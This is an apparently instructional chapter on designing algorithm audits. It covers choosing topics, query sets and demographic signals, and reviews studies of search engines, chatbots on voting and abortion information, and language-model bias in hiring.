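Metaxa and her colleagues describe auditing in general as a way to run randomised controlled experiments outside the laboratory, but their definition of an algorithm audit requires only repeated queries and observation of the output. Sweeney's study arguably fits the general description in spirit, since she varied the names, but the Netflix catalogue fits only the definition of an algorithm audit.

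The argument for using "audit" more broadly is that some harms involve no variable for an experiment to manipulate. In 2013 the scholar Safiya Noble searched Google for "black girls" and found that five of the top ten results were sexualised or pornographic. There was no equivalent query that should have returned the same page, and the results were objectionable regardless of any comparison. A chatbot that misstates the law is also wrong even if it misleads everyone equally. If only experiments counted as audits, researchers would need another name for this work, which addresses the same public concern about systems that outsiders cannot inspect.

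It is also probably too late to narrow the meaning of "audit". New York City has required companies that use AI tools in hiring to publish audit reports since 2023, and the Digital Services Act uses the term for its annual compliance checks. The wider meaning is more useful, provided that researchers state what they varied and what they only observed. As far as accounts of the SABRE case show, the rival airlines varied nothing and only recorded what the screens displayed, which was enough to help bring about an investigation.

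## Choosing the topic, the discrepancy and the platform

The rival airlines that compiled data on SABRE knew what to look for because flights were missing from its screens. A researcher without such a complaint has to choose a topic, a discrepancy and a platform. The topic is the subject matter of the queries, such as hiring or abortion law. The discrepancy is the gap the audit measures, often along an axis such as race or age. The platform is the system that receives the queries. Head and Metaxa teach the same three components, although they call the discrepancy axis the "attribute". They add that the platform can vary independently of the topic.

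### Changing one choice at a time

Bertrand and Mullainathan studied how race affects hiring. The economist Joanna Lahey also ran a correspondence study of hiring, but varied age instead. As Head and Metaxa summarise her study, she sent out résumés for women aged 35 to 62 in Massachusetts and Florida, and a younger applicant was 42% to 46% more likely than an older one to get an interview. Matching applicants is harder when they differ in age. A researcher can give a Black and a white applicant the same career, but giving a woman of 62 the career of a woman of 35 leaves 27 years of her life unaccounted for.

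Researchers can also keep the same axis and change the topic. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a widely used American healthcare program that assigns risk scores to patients. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because the program used the cost of a patient's care to measure need. Like Bertrand and Mullainathan, Obermeyer's team asked whether race made a difference where it should not, but they used health records instead of queries.

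Studies of gender discrepancies in hiring have produced different results on different platforms. Le Chen and colleagues found that the job sites Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder ranked men slightly higher than women with equivalent résumés. Bandy reports that when LinkedIn tested a new ranking method on its own search tool for recruiters, 95% of searches gave a representative mix of men and women, compared with 50% under the old method.

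The choice of platform can affect an audit's results more than the choice of questions. In October 2026, a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the broadcaster NPR, says accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. It reports that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

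*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports another contrast between platforms. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, built queries from false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

### Grounds for choosing

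Social scientists concentrated on housing and jobs because the law protected people there and inequality had concrete consequences. Regulators and courts can also act on a gap along a protected characteristic. But some important gaps fall outside the law. Head and Metaxa note that the European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not safeguard socioeconomic status, and Bandy points out that charging customers different prices for the same item is often legal. According to a popular rumour, Uber charges more when a customer's phone battery is low. Discrimination law doesn't cover battery level, but an audit could test the rumour, and many passengers would like to know the result.

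Another reason to choose a topic is the harm a wrong answer could do. In Salon's *AI's abortion misinformation problem* (2026), Kelly Baden of the Guttmacher Institute, which tracks abortion policy, gives the example of someone in Louisiana, where the law prohibits in-person abortion care. That person can still get care in Florida or Georgia before six weeks of pregnancy, so a misleading answer that wastes a few days may make them miss that limit. Similar reasoning drew auditors to elections. In a large experiment that Bandy cites, the number of people who said they would vote for a candidate rose by 39% when the search ranking favoured that candidate. Auditors then checked whether real search engines favoured one side, and mostly found small leanings or none.

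A researcher may also choose a topic because many people ask about it. According to an estimate in Salon, one in seven people have used AI for a health question instead of seeing a general practitioner. Good figures are harder to find for narrower topics such as abortion. Nobody has published reliable data on how many people ask chatbots about it, but the founder of I Need an A, a site that helps people find providers, told Salon that referrals from AI assistants had risen significantly over two years. The strongest argument for choosing a platform is usually its number of users. *Chatbots incitan a las mujeres a consultar fuentes de desinformación* (Dotto, 2026) adds the related argument that a handful of American companies now influence intimate medical decisions and disclose little about how their systems arrive at answers.

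Public controversy also attracts auditors. In October 2026, according to InfoVaticana's *68 eurodiputados cuestionan que los chatbots remitan a webs provida* (2026), 68 members of the European Parliament questioned the European Commission about chatbots that recommend anti-abortion resources, and the Christian legal group ADF International spoke of censorship. An audit on such a topic will attract readers, but half of them may reject the standard it uses. The stakes and the number of people affected are better grounds for choosing a topic, because together they roughly indicate how much harm an error does. If the topic is controversial, the queries need to be worded more carefully.

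### Four kinds of problem and two kinds of gap

Bandy sorted the 62 audits in his review by the type of problem being investigated. Discrimination means treating or affecting people differently because of traits such as race, age or location. Distortion means presenting media in a way that obscures an underlying reality. Exploitation means improperly using other people's content or sensitive personal information, and misjudgement means making a wrong prediction or classification.

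| Problem | Audits | Where auditors mostly looked |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | 29 | Search (18), recommendations (7) |
| Discrimination | 21 | Search, pricing and image recognition (5 each) |
| Misjudgement | 7 | Advertising (4), criminal justice (3) |
| Exploitation | 5 | Advertising (3), search (2) |

The earliest audit in the review, from 2012, found signs of discrimination in online prices, which differed by location and between simulated "affluent" and "budget conscious" shoppers. For distortion, Eslam Hussein and colleagues found that YouTube's search results offered more misinformation to people who had already watched some. In an example of exploitation, an audit of Google's advertising found that simulated users whose browsing suggested substance abuse saw different advertisements from other users, but Google's advertising settings page did not list that trait. Google also misjudged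 people's ages, inferring the right one for only 17% of women and 6% of men who were not logged in.

The four categories are hard to separate. When a second person applied the first version of Bandy's scheme to 12 of the studies, the two coders agreed only moderately (0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They revised the scheme and then agreed completely on another 12. Bandy also coded each study only by its main focus, so the audit of Google's advertising settings counts as exploitation, even though it also found that simulated men were more likely than simulated women to see advertisements for high-paying jobs. The counts are therefore a better guide to what researchers set out to find than to how common each problem is.

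An auditor who knows the kind of problem must still decide whether to compare two outputs that should match or to compare an output with a standard. Most audits of discrimination compare outputs, such as the prices shown to two shoppers. Audits of misjudgement need a standard, because an inferred age is wrong only in relation to a real one. But the kind of problem doesn't always determine the comparison. Matthew Kay and colleagues audited Google's image search for discrimination using official employment figures as a standard, which they compared with the share of women in pictures of an occupation. Hussein's study of distortion needed both kinds of comparison, because the researchers compared what YouTube showed to users with different histories and needed a standard for what counted as misinformation.

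Exploitation is the hardest to measure from outside. Nicholas Vincent and colleagues found that Wikipedia, which volunteers write, appeared on 81% of Google's results pages for trending searches and 90% for controversial topics. These figures show that Google relies on Wikipedia, but whether that is improper use depends on what one thinks Google owes the volunteers.

### What auditors have chosen so far

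Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024) repeated Bandy's review on a larger scale in *WEIRD Audits?*, covering 176 peer-reviewed audits of online platforms published up to the end of 2024. The title borrows a term from psychology for research subjects who are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. In every year since 2018, more than two-thirds of the audits have examined distortion. The counts below overlap because one study may cover several platforms or countries.

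| Choice | Most common | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Scraping with no simulated user, 87 | Scraping as a simulated user, 48; crowdsourcing, 32 |
| Type of system | Search, 78 | Recommendations, 55; advertising, 20; generative AI, 13 |
| Platform | Google Search, 67 | YouTube, 31; Bing, 16 |
| Country | United States, 100 | Germany, 24; United Kingdom, 10 |
| Language | English, 132 | German, 15; Russian, 9 |
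| Group attribute | Gender, 38 | Race, 17; age, 17 |

ChatGPT appears in only seven of the studies, and Instagram in two. Five studies covered content in Chinese and none covered content in Hindi, which has about 609 million speakers. Researchers could have queried most of these platforms from anywhere, so difficulty of access does not explain the pattern. Researchers' locations explain only part of it. American institutions took part in 96 of the studies and Swiss institutions in 15, yet no study focused on Switzerland.

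The concentration limits what anyone can infer about the rest of the world. Even if a company runs the same algorithm everywhere, the algorithm has different material to choose from in each language and country. In an example from Urman and colleagues, a social network that promotes right-leaning posts in the United States might not do so in a European country with many parties. The categories that studies use may not apply in other countries either. Of the 17 studies that examined race, 11 dealt only with the United States, and several used just two groups, such as Black and white. Most of the studies of gender (32 of 38) treated it as binary.

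Urman and colleagues searched a single database with English terms, which might have created some of the imbalance, but they found no further empirical audits when they searched in six other languages. The search would also have missed the many tests of generative AI that do not use the vocabulary of auditing, and the review left out work by journalists and campaign groups because it covered only academic papers. These omissions matter more for chatbots, whose true share of audits is therefore probably higher. Still, most of the evidence on search engines and chatbots is American and in English, so a researcher who wants to generalize should expect to repeat the queries elsewhere first.

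### From a topic to a query set

Auditors would learn little from sending a search engine the single query "elections", so they need a query set, which is the full list of exact queries, including every variation. Ideally, this would be a random sample of what people really ask. Resnick, Wu and Park (2023), in *Assessment of Discoverability Metrics for Harmful Content*, point out that outsiders cannot see a platform's search logs and must find a substitute. Vincent's team used searches that were trending on Google. Innovating for the Public Good used voters' own questions. In New Zealand, Cameron Lai and Markus Luczak-Roesch used searches that public officials might make in their daily work.

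The source of the queries can matter a great deal. A study of 350 Dutch users and 27 social and political queries found no substantial differences between users, despite researchers' worries that Google's personalisation would enclose people in their own opinions. In the New Zealand study, Lai and Luczak-Roesch asked 30 people to rate the relevance of results for the officials' work queries, and their findings suggest that personalisation removed up to 20% of the relevant results. The two studies also differed in country and method, but an auditor who had tried only political queries could easily have concluded that personalisation hardly matters.

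Auditors can also take their topics from opinion surveys. If a polling organisation regularly asks people which issues concern them, an auditor can use its list and avoid the suspicion of having picked convenient subjects. AI Watchman, a system that tracks chatbots' refusals over time, likewise starts from a fixed list of social issues. An auditor with such a list still has to word the questions, and people who tell a pollster that immigration worries them may never ask a chatbot about it.

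Templates solve the problem of wording by keeping a sentence the same except for one part. In an audit like the one on abortion law, "Can I get an abortion in [state]?" yields 50 queries that differ only in the state, so the answers are easy to compare. But any oddity in the template affects all 50. Using several templates with the same meaning helps show whether the result depends on one phrase.

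### Harmful and sensitive queries

TrustLab, a company that measures harmful content on social media, paid the University of Michigan's Center for Social Media Responsibility to examine one of its measures. The contract left Resnick and colleagues free to publish. The measure, which TrustLab calls discoverability, is the share of harmful items among the top five results for searches on a chosen set of sensitive topics.

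Resnick and colleagues distinguish harmful queries from sensitive ones. Someone who makes a harmful query is looking for harmful content, such as a hate group's videos, so a high score means that the platform helps people find what they want. Someone who makes a sensitive query wants ordinary information on a subject where harmful material may turn up, so a high score means that the platform exposes people to material they weren't looking for. If an auditor mixes the two kinds in one set, the overall score doesn't describe either group of users.

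Random queries would mostly return nothing harmful, so measuring the rate of harm that way would take too many queries. Resnick and colleagues suggest starting from a country's most popular searches and keeping those with at least one harmful item in the first ten results. This is practical, but it changes what the harm rate measures. Suppose that 1,000 popular searches return 10,000 results, of which 20 are harmful, each from a different search. The true rate is 0.2%. Keeping only the 20 searches with a harmful result leaves 200 results, and the rate rises to 10%. If a second country has 200 harmful results among 10,000, again one per search, its true rate is 2%, but its filtered rate is also 10%. Audits should therefore always report how many searches passed the filter alongside the filtered rate.

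Using identical queries everywhere would make countries and platforms easier to compare, but it would exclude local elections, and some search tools handle the same phrase differently. Resnick and colleagues prefer to keep the procedure constant and let the words vary. For each topic, the auditor generates candidate queries, runs them, counts how many results are on topic and keeps the most precise queries. The auditor then repeats the process, counting only results that earlier queries missed. Comparisons make sense as long as the procedure has a simple description, such as "the best queries on the most popular sensitive topics". If it can only be described as "some queries on some sensitive topics", a difference between Poland and Slovakia may come from the choice of topics.

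Topics also lose public interest, and replacing them can create a trend by itself. Suppose nine topics have an average score of 10%, and the auditor adds a tenth that scores 20%. The average rises to 11%, although nothing on the platform has changed. Stock market indexes have the same problem when one company replaces another, and Resnick and colleagues borrow the solution, which is to adjust the divisor. Here the scores total 110 points, and dividing by 11 instead of 10 keeps the index at 10% until a topic's score changes. The researchers also warn against choosing new topics for their high scores, because such topics tend to enter near their peak and the index would keep falling afterwards.

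A platform that knows the query set could also clean up the results for those exact queries and leave similar ones alone. To check for this, the auditor can add a few new queries on an old topic each time the audit is repeated. If the new queries return much more harmful material than the repeated ones, the platform may be optimising for the test.

### Neutral and loaded wording

Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, built a query set that separates topic from wording. They identified 20 claims that recur in Russian state media and wrote two queries for each, one neutral and one that included the propaganda. For example, they paired "Effects of Western sanctions on Europe's economy" with "Western sanctions are ruining Europe's economy". Native speakers translated the queries, giving 40 in each of nine languages. On 29 and 30 January 2024, scripts in six world regions sent all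 360 queries to Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo.

The search engines returned links to 30,265 different pages. Annotators read a sample and decided whether each page supported the claim behind the query, using a fixed yes-or-no question such as whether sanctions mainly harm the European Union. Pages that only discussed or debunked the claim did not count. Of the 2,183 pages in the final set, 388 (18%) supported the claim.

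Pairing the queries lets researchers test whether loaded wording brings back more propaganda, but the 18% rate can't be used for this because it combines results from loaded and neutral queries. About 53% of the sampled results came from loaded queries, so the overall rate would be 18% if both kinds of query returned propaganda equally often, but also if the rate were 28% for loaded queries and 7% for neutral ones. Tonneau and colleagues were mainly interested in how well software detects propaganda and don't report separate rates, but each record in their dataset includes the framing of its query, so other researchers can calculate them.

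The separate rates for each language support the concern about English-only audits. For translations of the same queries, the share of supporting pages was 20% in English, 36% in Russian and 8% in Hindi. An audit in English alone would have understated the share for Russian speakers and overstated it for Hindi speakers.

The choice of claims also affected how reliably people could judge the results. When annotators judged whether a page supported the view that Russia's economy can prosper despite sanctions, a third person had to settle disagreements in 25% of cases. This happened in 4% of cases for the claim that the Ukrainian army is weak because it includes gay soldiers. Researchers who choose topics that call for interpretation should plan for more annotators.

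### Unwanted pregnancy as a topic

A topic can also be a user's situation, such as an unwanted pregnancy. In 2026 AlgorithmWatch, a non-governmental organisation, audited how chatbots answer questions about unwanted pregnancy and where to get advice. *KI-Chatbots* (2026), an article by the German IT company ctsd, reports that the audit evaluated 270 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude. About 46 of the answers (17%) recommended Profemina, an organisation that says it aims to dissuade women from abortion. None of the answers disclosed that aim. The chatbots listed Profemina alongside officially recognised advice centres as if it were one of them.

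Moore (2026), in *Irish MEPs write to Health Minister as AI chatbots refer women*, reports a higher figure from AlgorithmWatch's investigation, that at least one in four queries produced a link to an anti-abortion website. The lower figure covers only Profemina, and other groups also run such sites.

Starting from a situation, such as an unwanted pregnancy, has an advantage over starting from a subject, such as "abortion". Someone in that situation may be undecided and may ask only where to find help. A question that leaves the decision open does not push the chatbot towards either side, so its recommendations are more informative. The standard that an advice service should make its purpose clear is also easier to defend than a view about abortion itself, because a reader who opposes abortion could still accept it. Readers would be less likely to agree that a chatbot should never mention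 Profemina.

The newsletter post *Our Anti-Abortion, AI Dystopia* quotes journalists at openDemocracy, who ran a related test in the United Kingdom, Germany and Italy and reported that all four chatbots presented information from at least one anti-abortion group. Whether a chatbot does this at least once depends heavily on how many questions the researcher asks, so the finding is not necessarily worse than 17%, though it sounds more damning. If a chatbot names such a group in 17% of its answers, and each answer is independent of the others, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* answers is 1 − 0.83ⁿ, or 84% for ten questions and 98% for twenty. It is safer to report the share of answers, because that does not grow with the number of questions.

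### When the query set produces the finding

Other tests on the same topic found opposite slants. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, asked four chatbots "What is a crisis pregnancy center?" and found a slant against these anti-abortion centres, complaining that three of the chatbots recommended Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions, or used it as a source. Later that year, Campaign for Accountability's *AI Chatbots Point Women to Unproven and Unethical “Abortion Pill Reversal”* (2025) reported that five chatbots and AI search tools had directed women to an anti-abortion hotline.

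Both findings can be accurate because the queries were so different. The first group asked for the definition of a kind of centre that Planned Parenthood has written about critically. Bloomberg's *AI Chatbots Give Harmful Tip to Users Seeking Abortion Reversal* (2025) explains that the second asked whether an abortion pill could be reversed. The hotline uses the term "reversal" to market an unproven treatment, so a system that looks for matching text is likely to find the hotline. That is a serious danger for a woman who has taken the first pill and has doubts, but queries about reversal cannot show how often chatbots steer people who ask about something else towards anti-abortion groups.

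The location of the searches can narrow a finding in the same way. In an earlier study by Campaign for Accountability, Google's AI summaries presented ultrasound scans as a way for women to make informed choices, and cited crisis pregnancy centres as sources. The Star's *Google’s AI Overviews echo anti-abortion messaging, report finds* (2025) reports that the group ran those searches in Arizona, Florida and Wisconsin, which all require an ultrasound before an abortion. It is sensible to look for the problem in these states, but the results are a poor basis for estimating how common it is across the country.

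Whether a loaded query is a mistake depends on the claim it has to support. Investigate Europe's *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* describes a test in which reporters asked seven chatbots for the "top 10 online casinos not on Gamstop in the UK". Gamstop lets problem gamblers block their own access to legal gambling sites. All seven recommended sites that might evade it. The query almost determines the answer, but a gambler trying to get round his own block might type the same thing. It is therefore a fair test of whether chatbots protect that person, but it would be a misleading measure of how they answer gambling questions in general.

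Even a large, neutral query set can mislead if it covers the wrong part of a topic. Hussein's audit of YouTube found that watching misinformation led to more of it in search results on several subjects, but not on vaccines, so an audit of vaccines alone would have missed the effect.

Auditors can guard against these problems by writing down the rule for choosing queries before they see any answers, and by publishing every query with its result. On a divisive topic, they can pair each question that one side would ask with one from the other side. They can also recalculate the main result with each query left out in turn, to see whether it depends on a single question. MRC Free Speech America's test can't be checked this way because it consists of one question.

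## Comparing treatment across groups of people

In the algorithm audits closest to Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, the researcher keeps the request the same and changes the person it concerns. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the researcher will probably report bias. Researchers also call a system biased when it selects fewer people from one group or makes more mistakes about them. Each of these findings needs different evidence, and a system can show any one without the others.

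### Treatment, outcomes and errors

A difference in treatment is a gap between the answers to cases that are identical except for the group. When a screening tool answers only yes or no, the average effect of a name comes down to a count. If *b* of *n* résumés pass only under a man's name and *c* pass only under a woman's, then

treatment gap = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

Résumés that get the same answer under both names add nothing to the gap. If 60 of 1,000 résumés get a favourable answer only under the man's name and 40 only under the woman's, the gap is 2 percentage points in favour of men.

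A difference in outcomes is a gap between groups of real people, who may also differ in experience, schooling and much else. In American hiring, auditors usually express it as a selection-rate ratio, or impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The women's rate is 0.4 and the men's is 0.5, so the ratio is 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, American enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio in this example is exactly at the threshold, and it would fall to 0.78 if one fewer woman advanced. The rule is not the legal test for discrimination, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls it "merely a rule of thumb". It also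 ignores sample size. If 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women advance, the ratio is 0.6, but chance could easily produce that difference.

A difference in errors is a gap in how often the system is wrong, which a researcher can measure only by knowing the right answers:

error rate = wrong decisions about the group / all decisions about the group

Suppose half of the 100 men and half of the 100 women are qualified, and a tool selects 50 of each. The impact ratio is 1. But if 45 of the selected men are qualified, the tool has wrongly accepted 5 men and wrongly rejected 5, an error rate of 10%. If only 30 of the selected women are qualified, it has wrongly accepted 20 women and wrongly rejected 20, an error rate of 40%. Swapping the names might not reveal this difference either, because the tool could be misjudging something else, such as career breaks. Vecchione and colleagues therefore treat unequal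 error rates as different in nature from the discriminatory treatment that audit studies examine.

An outside auditor can invent matched cases to measure treatment, but can rarely measure outcomes, because real applicants and reliable records of their ability are hard to get. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues were able to compare the two. Through a public records request, they obtained applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, and they used the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview. They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, rate each applicant from 1 to 5.

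Which groups passed more often depended on the pass mark. When only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White ones. With a pass mark of 4, White applicants passed more often, and with 3 the groups were nearly equal. The pool was too small for precise ratios, and the groups may also have differed in their qualifications.

To measure treatment, the researchers made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. On these versions, GPT-3.5 gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to White ones. Swapping names can miss the effects of other details in an application. When the researchers removed names and pronouns from the real applications, the impact ratios hardly changed, and models could still infer race and gender from the remaining text.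 If a tool deletes names before reading an application, a name swap will correctly show that the name has no effect, but the tool may still disadvantage a group through other details associated with it.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru measured how often software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ gave the wrong label when classifying faces in photographs as male or female. Researchers can test one résumé under two names, but no face has two natural skin colours, so Buolamwini and Gebru compared error rates across photographs of different people, grouped by skin type and gender.

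The software mislabelled up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The two figures come from different companies' products, so their ratio doesn't describe any single product. An overall accuracy figure can hide a gap this large. If a tenth of the test photographs show darker-skinned women, and a product gets 34.7% of them wrong but only 1% of everyone else, its overall error rate is 4.4%.

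Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, counts *Gender Shades* as a social science audit study applied to AI. *Gender Shades* established that the products worked worse for darker-skinned women, even though it lacks the matched pairs of a strict audit study and so can't isolate skin colour as the cause.

Head and Metaxa report that, in a follow-up, services improved at the companies researchers had contacted but not at other companies. They conclude that companies can fix such gaps if they want to. The researchers did not randomly choose which companies to contact, so other differences between the companies may have contributed.

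### How a query conveys a person's group

An audit of treatment needs a signal, and every signal conveys something besides the attribute the researcher has in mind.

| Signal | Example | What else it may convey |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Lakisha, Emily | Class, citizenship, age |
| Title or pronoun | "Mrs.", "he/him" | Marital status, political outlook |
| Explicit statement | "I am a Black woman" | That the query may be a test |
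| Photograph | A portrait on a profile | Age, dress, attractiveness |
| Dialect | African American English | Schooling, formality |
| Membership, language or award | A society for Black engineers | Skills that matter for the job |

Stating a person's group explicitly is the clearest signal, but it may be the one developers have prepared for best. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found reduced bias in recent models when the prompt stated gender or race. It also cites a study in which models that passed explicit tests still followed stereotypes when choosing between two candidates. Subtler signals can have large effects. In other studies the paper reviews, language models suggested less prestigious jobs to people who wrote in African American English, and GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when it listed awards related to disability.

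Removing names from applications does not remove subtle sociocultural markers. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) examines anonymised résumés in which these markers are the only signs of a candidate's group. The model receives two résumés for the same job and is asked to choose the stronger one or call a tie.

Researchers can check whether a signal works by asking the model to identify the group. Gaebler and colleagues did this with eight models, and in most cases the answers matched the intended race and gender more than 90% of the time. Most exceptions were refusals or nonsense from weaker models. In a similar check by Keita and colleagues, models correctly identified Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants at least 98.5% of the time, but Native American applicants only 48% of the time and White applicants 8%. Most of the other answers were that the group could not be determined. A comparison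 between "Black" and "White" résumés may therefore compare an applicant whose race is apparent with one whose race is not.

### Whether names signal race or class

Critics of résumé studies object that distinctively Black names are more common in poorer families, so an employer who turns down an applicant named Lakisha may be reacting to the class her name suggests rather than her race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this by comparing each name's callbacks with the education of mothers who had given their children that name. Within each race, names given by less educated mothers did not get clearly fewer callbacks. This is some evidence against the objection, but the test was weak because it had only nine names for each combination of race and sex.

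Gaddis later asked people to guess race from names and found that they more readily recognised names as Black if less educated Black mothers tended to choose them. A researcher who picks the most recognisable Black names will therefore tend to pick working-class ones. Gaebler and colleagues ran this risk in their study of language models, because they ranked names from North Carolina's voter file by how strongly they predicted race and gender, then took the top twenty for each group.

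The easiest way to keep unusual names from skewing the results is to use many names per group. Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates for Black women ran from 2.2% for Aisha to 9.6% for Ebony, so the result of a study with one name per group could have depended heavily on which names it used. Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 full names per group and put each on at most 12 résumés. But averaging over many names doesn't remove an association that most of them share, such as a poor background.

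Pretesting names deals with class more directly. *The Silicon Ceiling* (Armstrong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) took its names from a list that other researchers had already tested on people. The chosen names clearly signalled race and gender, were about equally likely to seem working-class or middle-class, and were unlikely to suggest an immigrant. But a model may not associate the same things with a name as people do. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) found that a name's frequency in a body of text affected which résumés the models selected. Names used to audit a language model should therefore be similar in frequency as well as class.

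Researchers can also vary the kind of signal. If a name, a pronoun and a club membership all shift the answers in the same direction, class is a less likely explanation than if only the name does. This works best when the researcher tests each signal separately, because a gap between résumés that differ in all three could come from any of them.

A résumé with no name isn't necessarily a neutral baseline. Armstrong and colleagues tried labelling applicants "Anonymous" or "Anonymized". The scores for the two labels were quite different from each other and from those for the named résumés, so the researchers left both labels out of the analysis.

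### Language models as recruiters

Armstrong and colleagues ran an early hiring audit of a language model. They took one résumé for each of ten occupations, from cashier to chief executive, and had careers advisers check them. They gave GPT-3.5 each résumé under 32 names, four for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. They used three prompts to get an overall rating, the likelihood of an interview and the likelihood of hiring, each on a scale from 1 to 100. Running every combination 50 times produced 48,000 scores. They first checked that the model scored a teacher's résumé lower for a software job than for a teaching job, since differences between names would mean little if the model ignored qualifications.

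On the rating prompt, White names scored 1.1 points above Asian names, 0.9 above Black names and 0.8 above Hispanic names. Neither of the other prompts produced a significant overall race gap, so an auditor who had tried only the interview prompt would have reported no racial bias.

The researchers found larger differences when they asked GPT-3.5 to write a résumé for each name. Women's résumés had an average of 16 months less work experience than men's. The prompt described an applicant in the United States, but 15 of the 80 résumés for Asian names included education or work in Asia. No résumé for a White or Black name included anything abroad. A model has little room to use stereotypes when it scores a finished résumé, because the facts are already in the document.

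*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models, each on 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in first and last name. Each prompt contained a real job posting and one applicant, with instructions to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a telephone interview. GPT-3.5 output "yes" for only the applicant with the White name in 953 pairs and for only the applicant with the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in the rate of "yes" answers.

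The other 13 models came out in 2024 or later. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. On gender, GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, but ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

Gao and colleagues say that GPT-3.5's racial gap is larger than the gap in a recent experiment on human employers, which they put at 1.6 points within the same employer. Keita and colleagues put that experiment's gap at 2.1 points, which would make the model about as biased as the employers.

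Keita and colleagues had five models estimate salaries from 2,484 public résumés. They made 12 versions of each résumé, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Each model assessed every version in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert with training in fairness. When told to use the entire profile, every model in both roles estimated a higher average salary for men than for women, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

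Part of that gap came from wording. The men's versions included adjectives such as "decisive" and the women's "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way. To separate the effect of this wording from that of names, titles and pronouns, the researchers used 300 résumés that paired each set of adjectives and phrases with both male and female names, titles and pronouns. Male names, titles and pronouns raised the salary in three of four models for the ordinary recruiter and in one of four for the senior expert. The male wording raised it in all four models for both. Where names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, so the headline figures overstate the effect of gender alone.

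### Why the results point in opposite directions

Other large audits have also produced conflicting results. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, used 332,044 real job postings to ask several open-source models whether to call back a man or an equally qualified woman. Most favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. Jiafu An and colleagues tested five models on about 361,000 invented résumés (described in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*). The models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage. Wilson and Caliskan tested three models that rank résumés by how closely the text matches a job description.

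| Audit | Task | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Score a résumé | No clear overall gap | White names ahead on one prompt of three |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Score a teaching application | Women ahead | Minorities generally ahead |
| Wilson and Caliskan | Match résumés to a job | Women ahead in 11.1% of tests | White names ahead in 85.1% of tests |
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Call back a man or a woman | Men mostly ahead | Not compared |
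| VoxDev | Assess a résumé | Women ahead | Black men behind |
| Gao and colleagues | Answer yes or no to an interview | Men ahead in GPT-3.5, women in most later models | White names ahead in GPT-3.5, Black names in most later models |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary | Men ahead | No consistent pattern |

Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal in their results to changes in training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further to give acceptable answers, and this further training may have overcorrected for the prejudice in the text. Gaebler and colleagues offer a similar explanation in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), the published version of their study. Neither team tested the explanation, which would require auditing the same model before and after the further training.

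The age of the models can't fully explain why the audits disagree, so some of the disagreement must come from how researchers design their tests. Gao and colleagues' only model from 2023, GPT-3.5, favoured White names and men, but in Gaebler and colleagues' study GPT-3.5 favoured minorities and women. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two résumé audits of the same version of ChatGPT, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found neither.

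Results depend partly on which decision is tested. A model could invite slightly more women to interview and still suggest lower salaries for them, so Gao's results and Keita's can both be right. Results also depend on how gender is signaled. Gao and colleagues changed only names, Keita and colleagues also changed the wording, and Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi asked about a man and a woman directly. When two candidates are equally qualified, a model has little to go on except gender, so stereotypes about the job may have more influence than they would with a full résumé.

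Small details of the prompt can also change the answer. Keita and colleagues cite a study in which acceptance rates shifted across 820 versions of the prompt. In another, adding realistic context to a hiring prompt produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female applicants, even though the prompt warned against bias. Gaebler and colleagues' results, by contrast, held when they reworded the prompt, removed the interviews or substituted a mostly White school district. These checks make the results more convincing for teaching jobs but do not show that they apply to other work.

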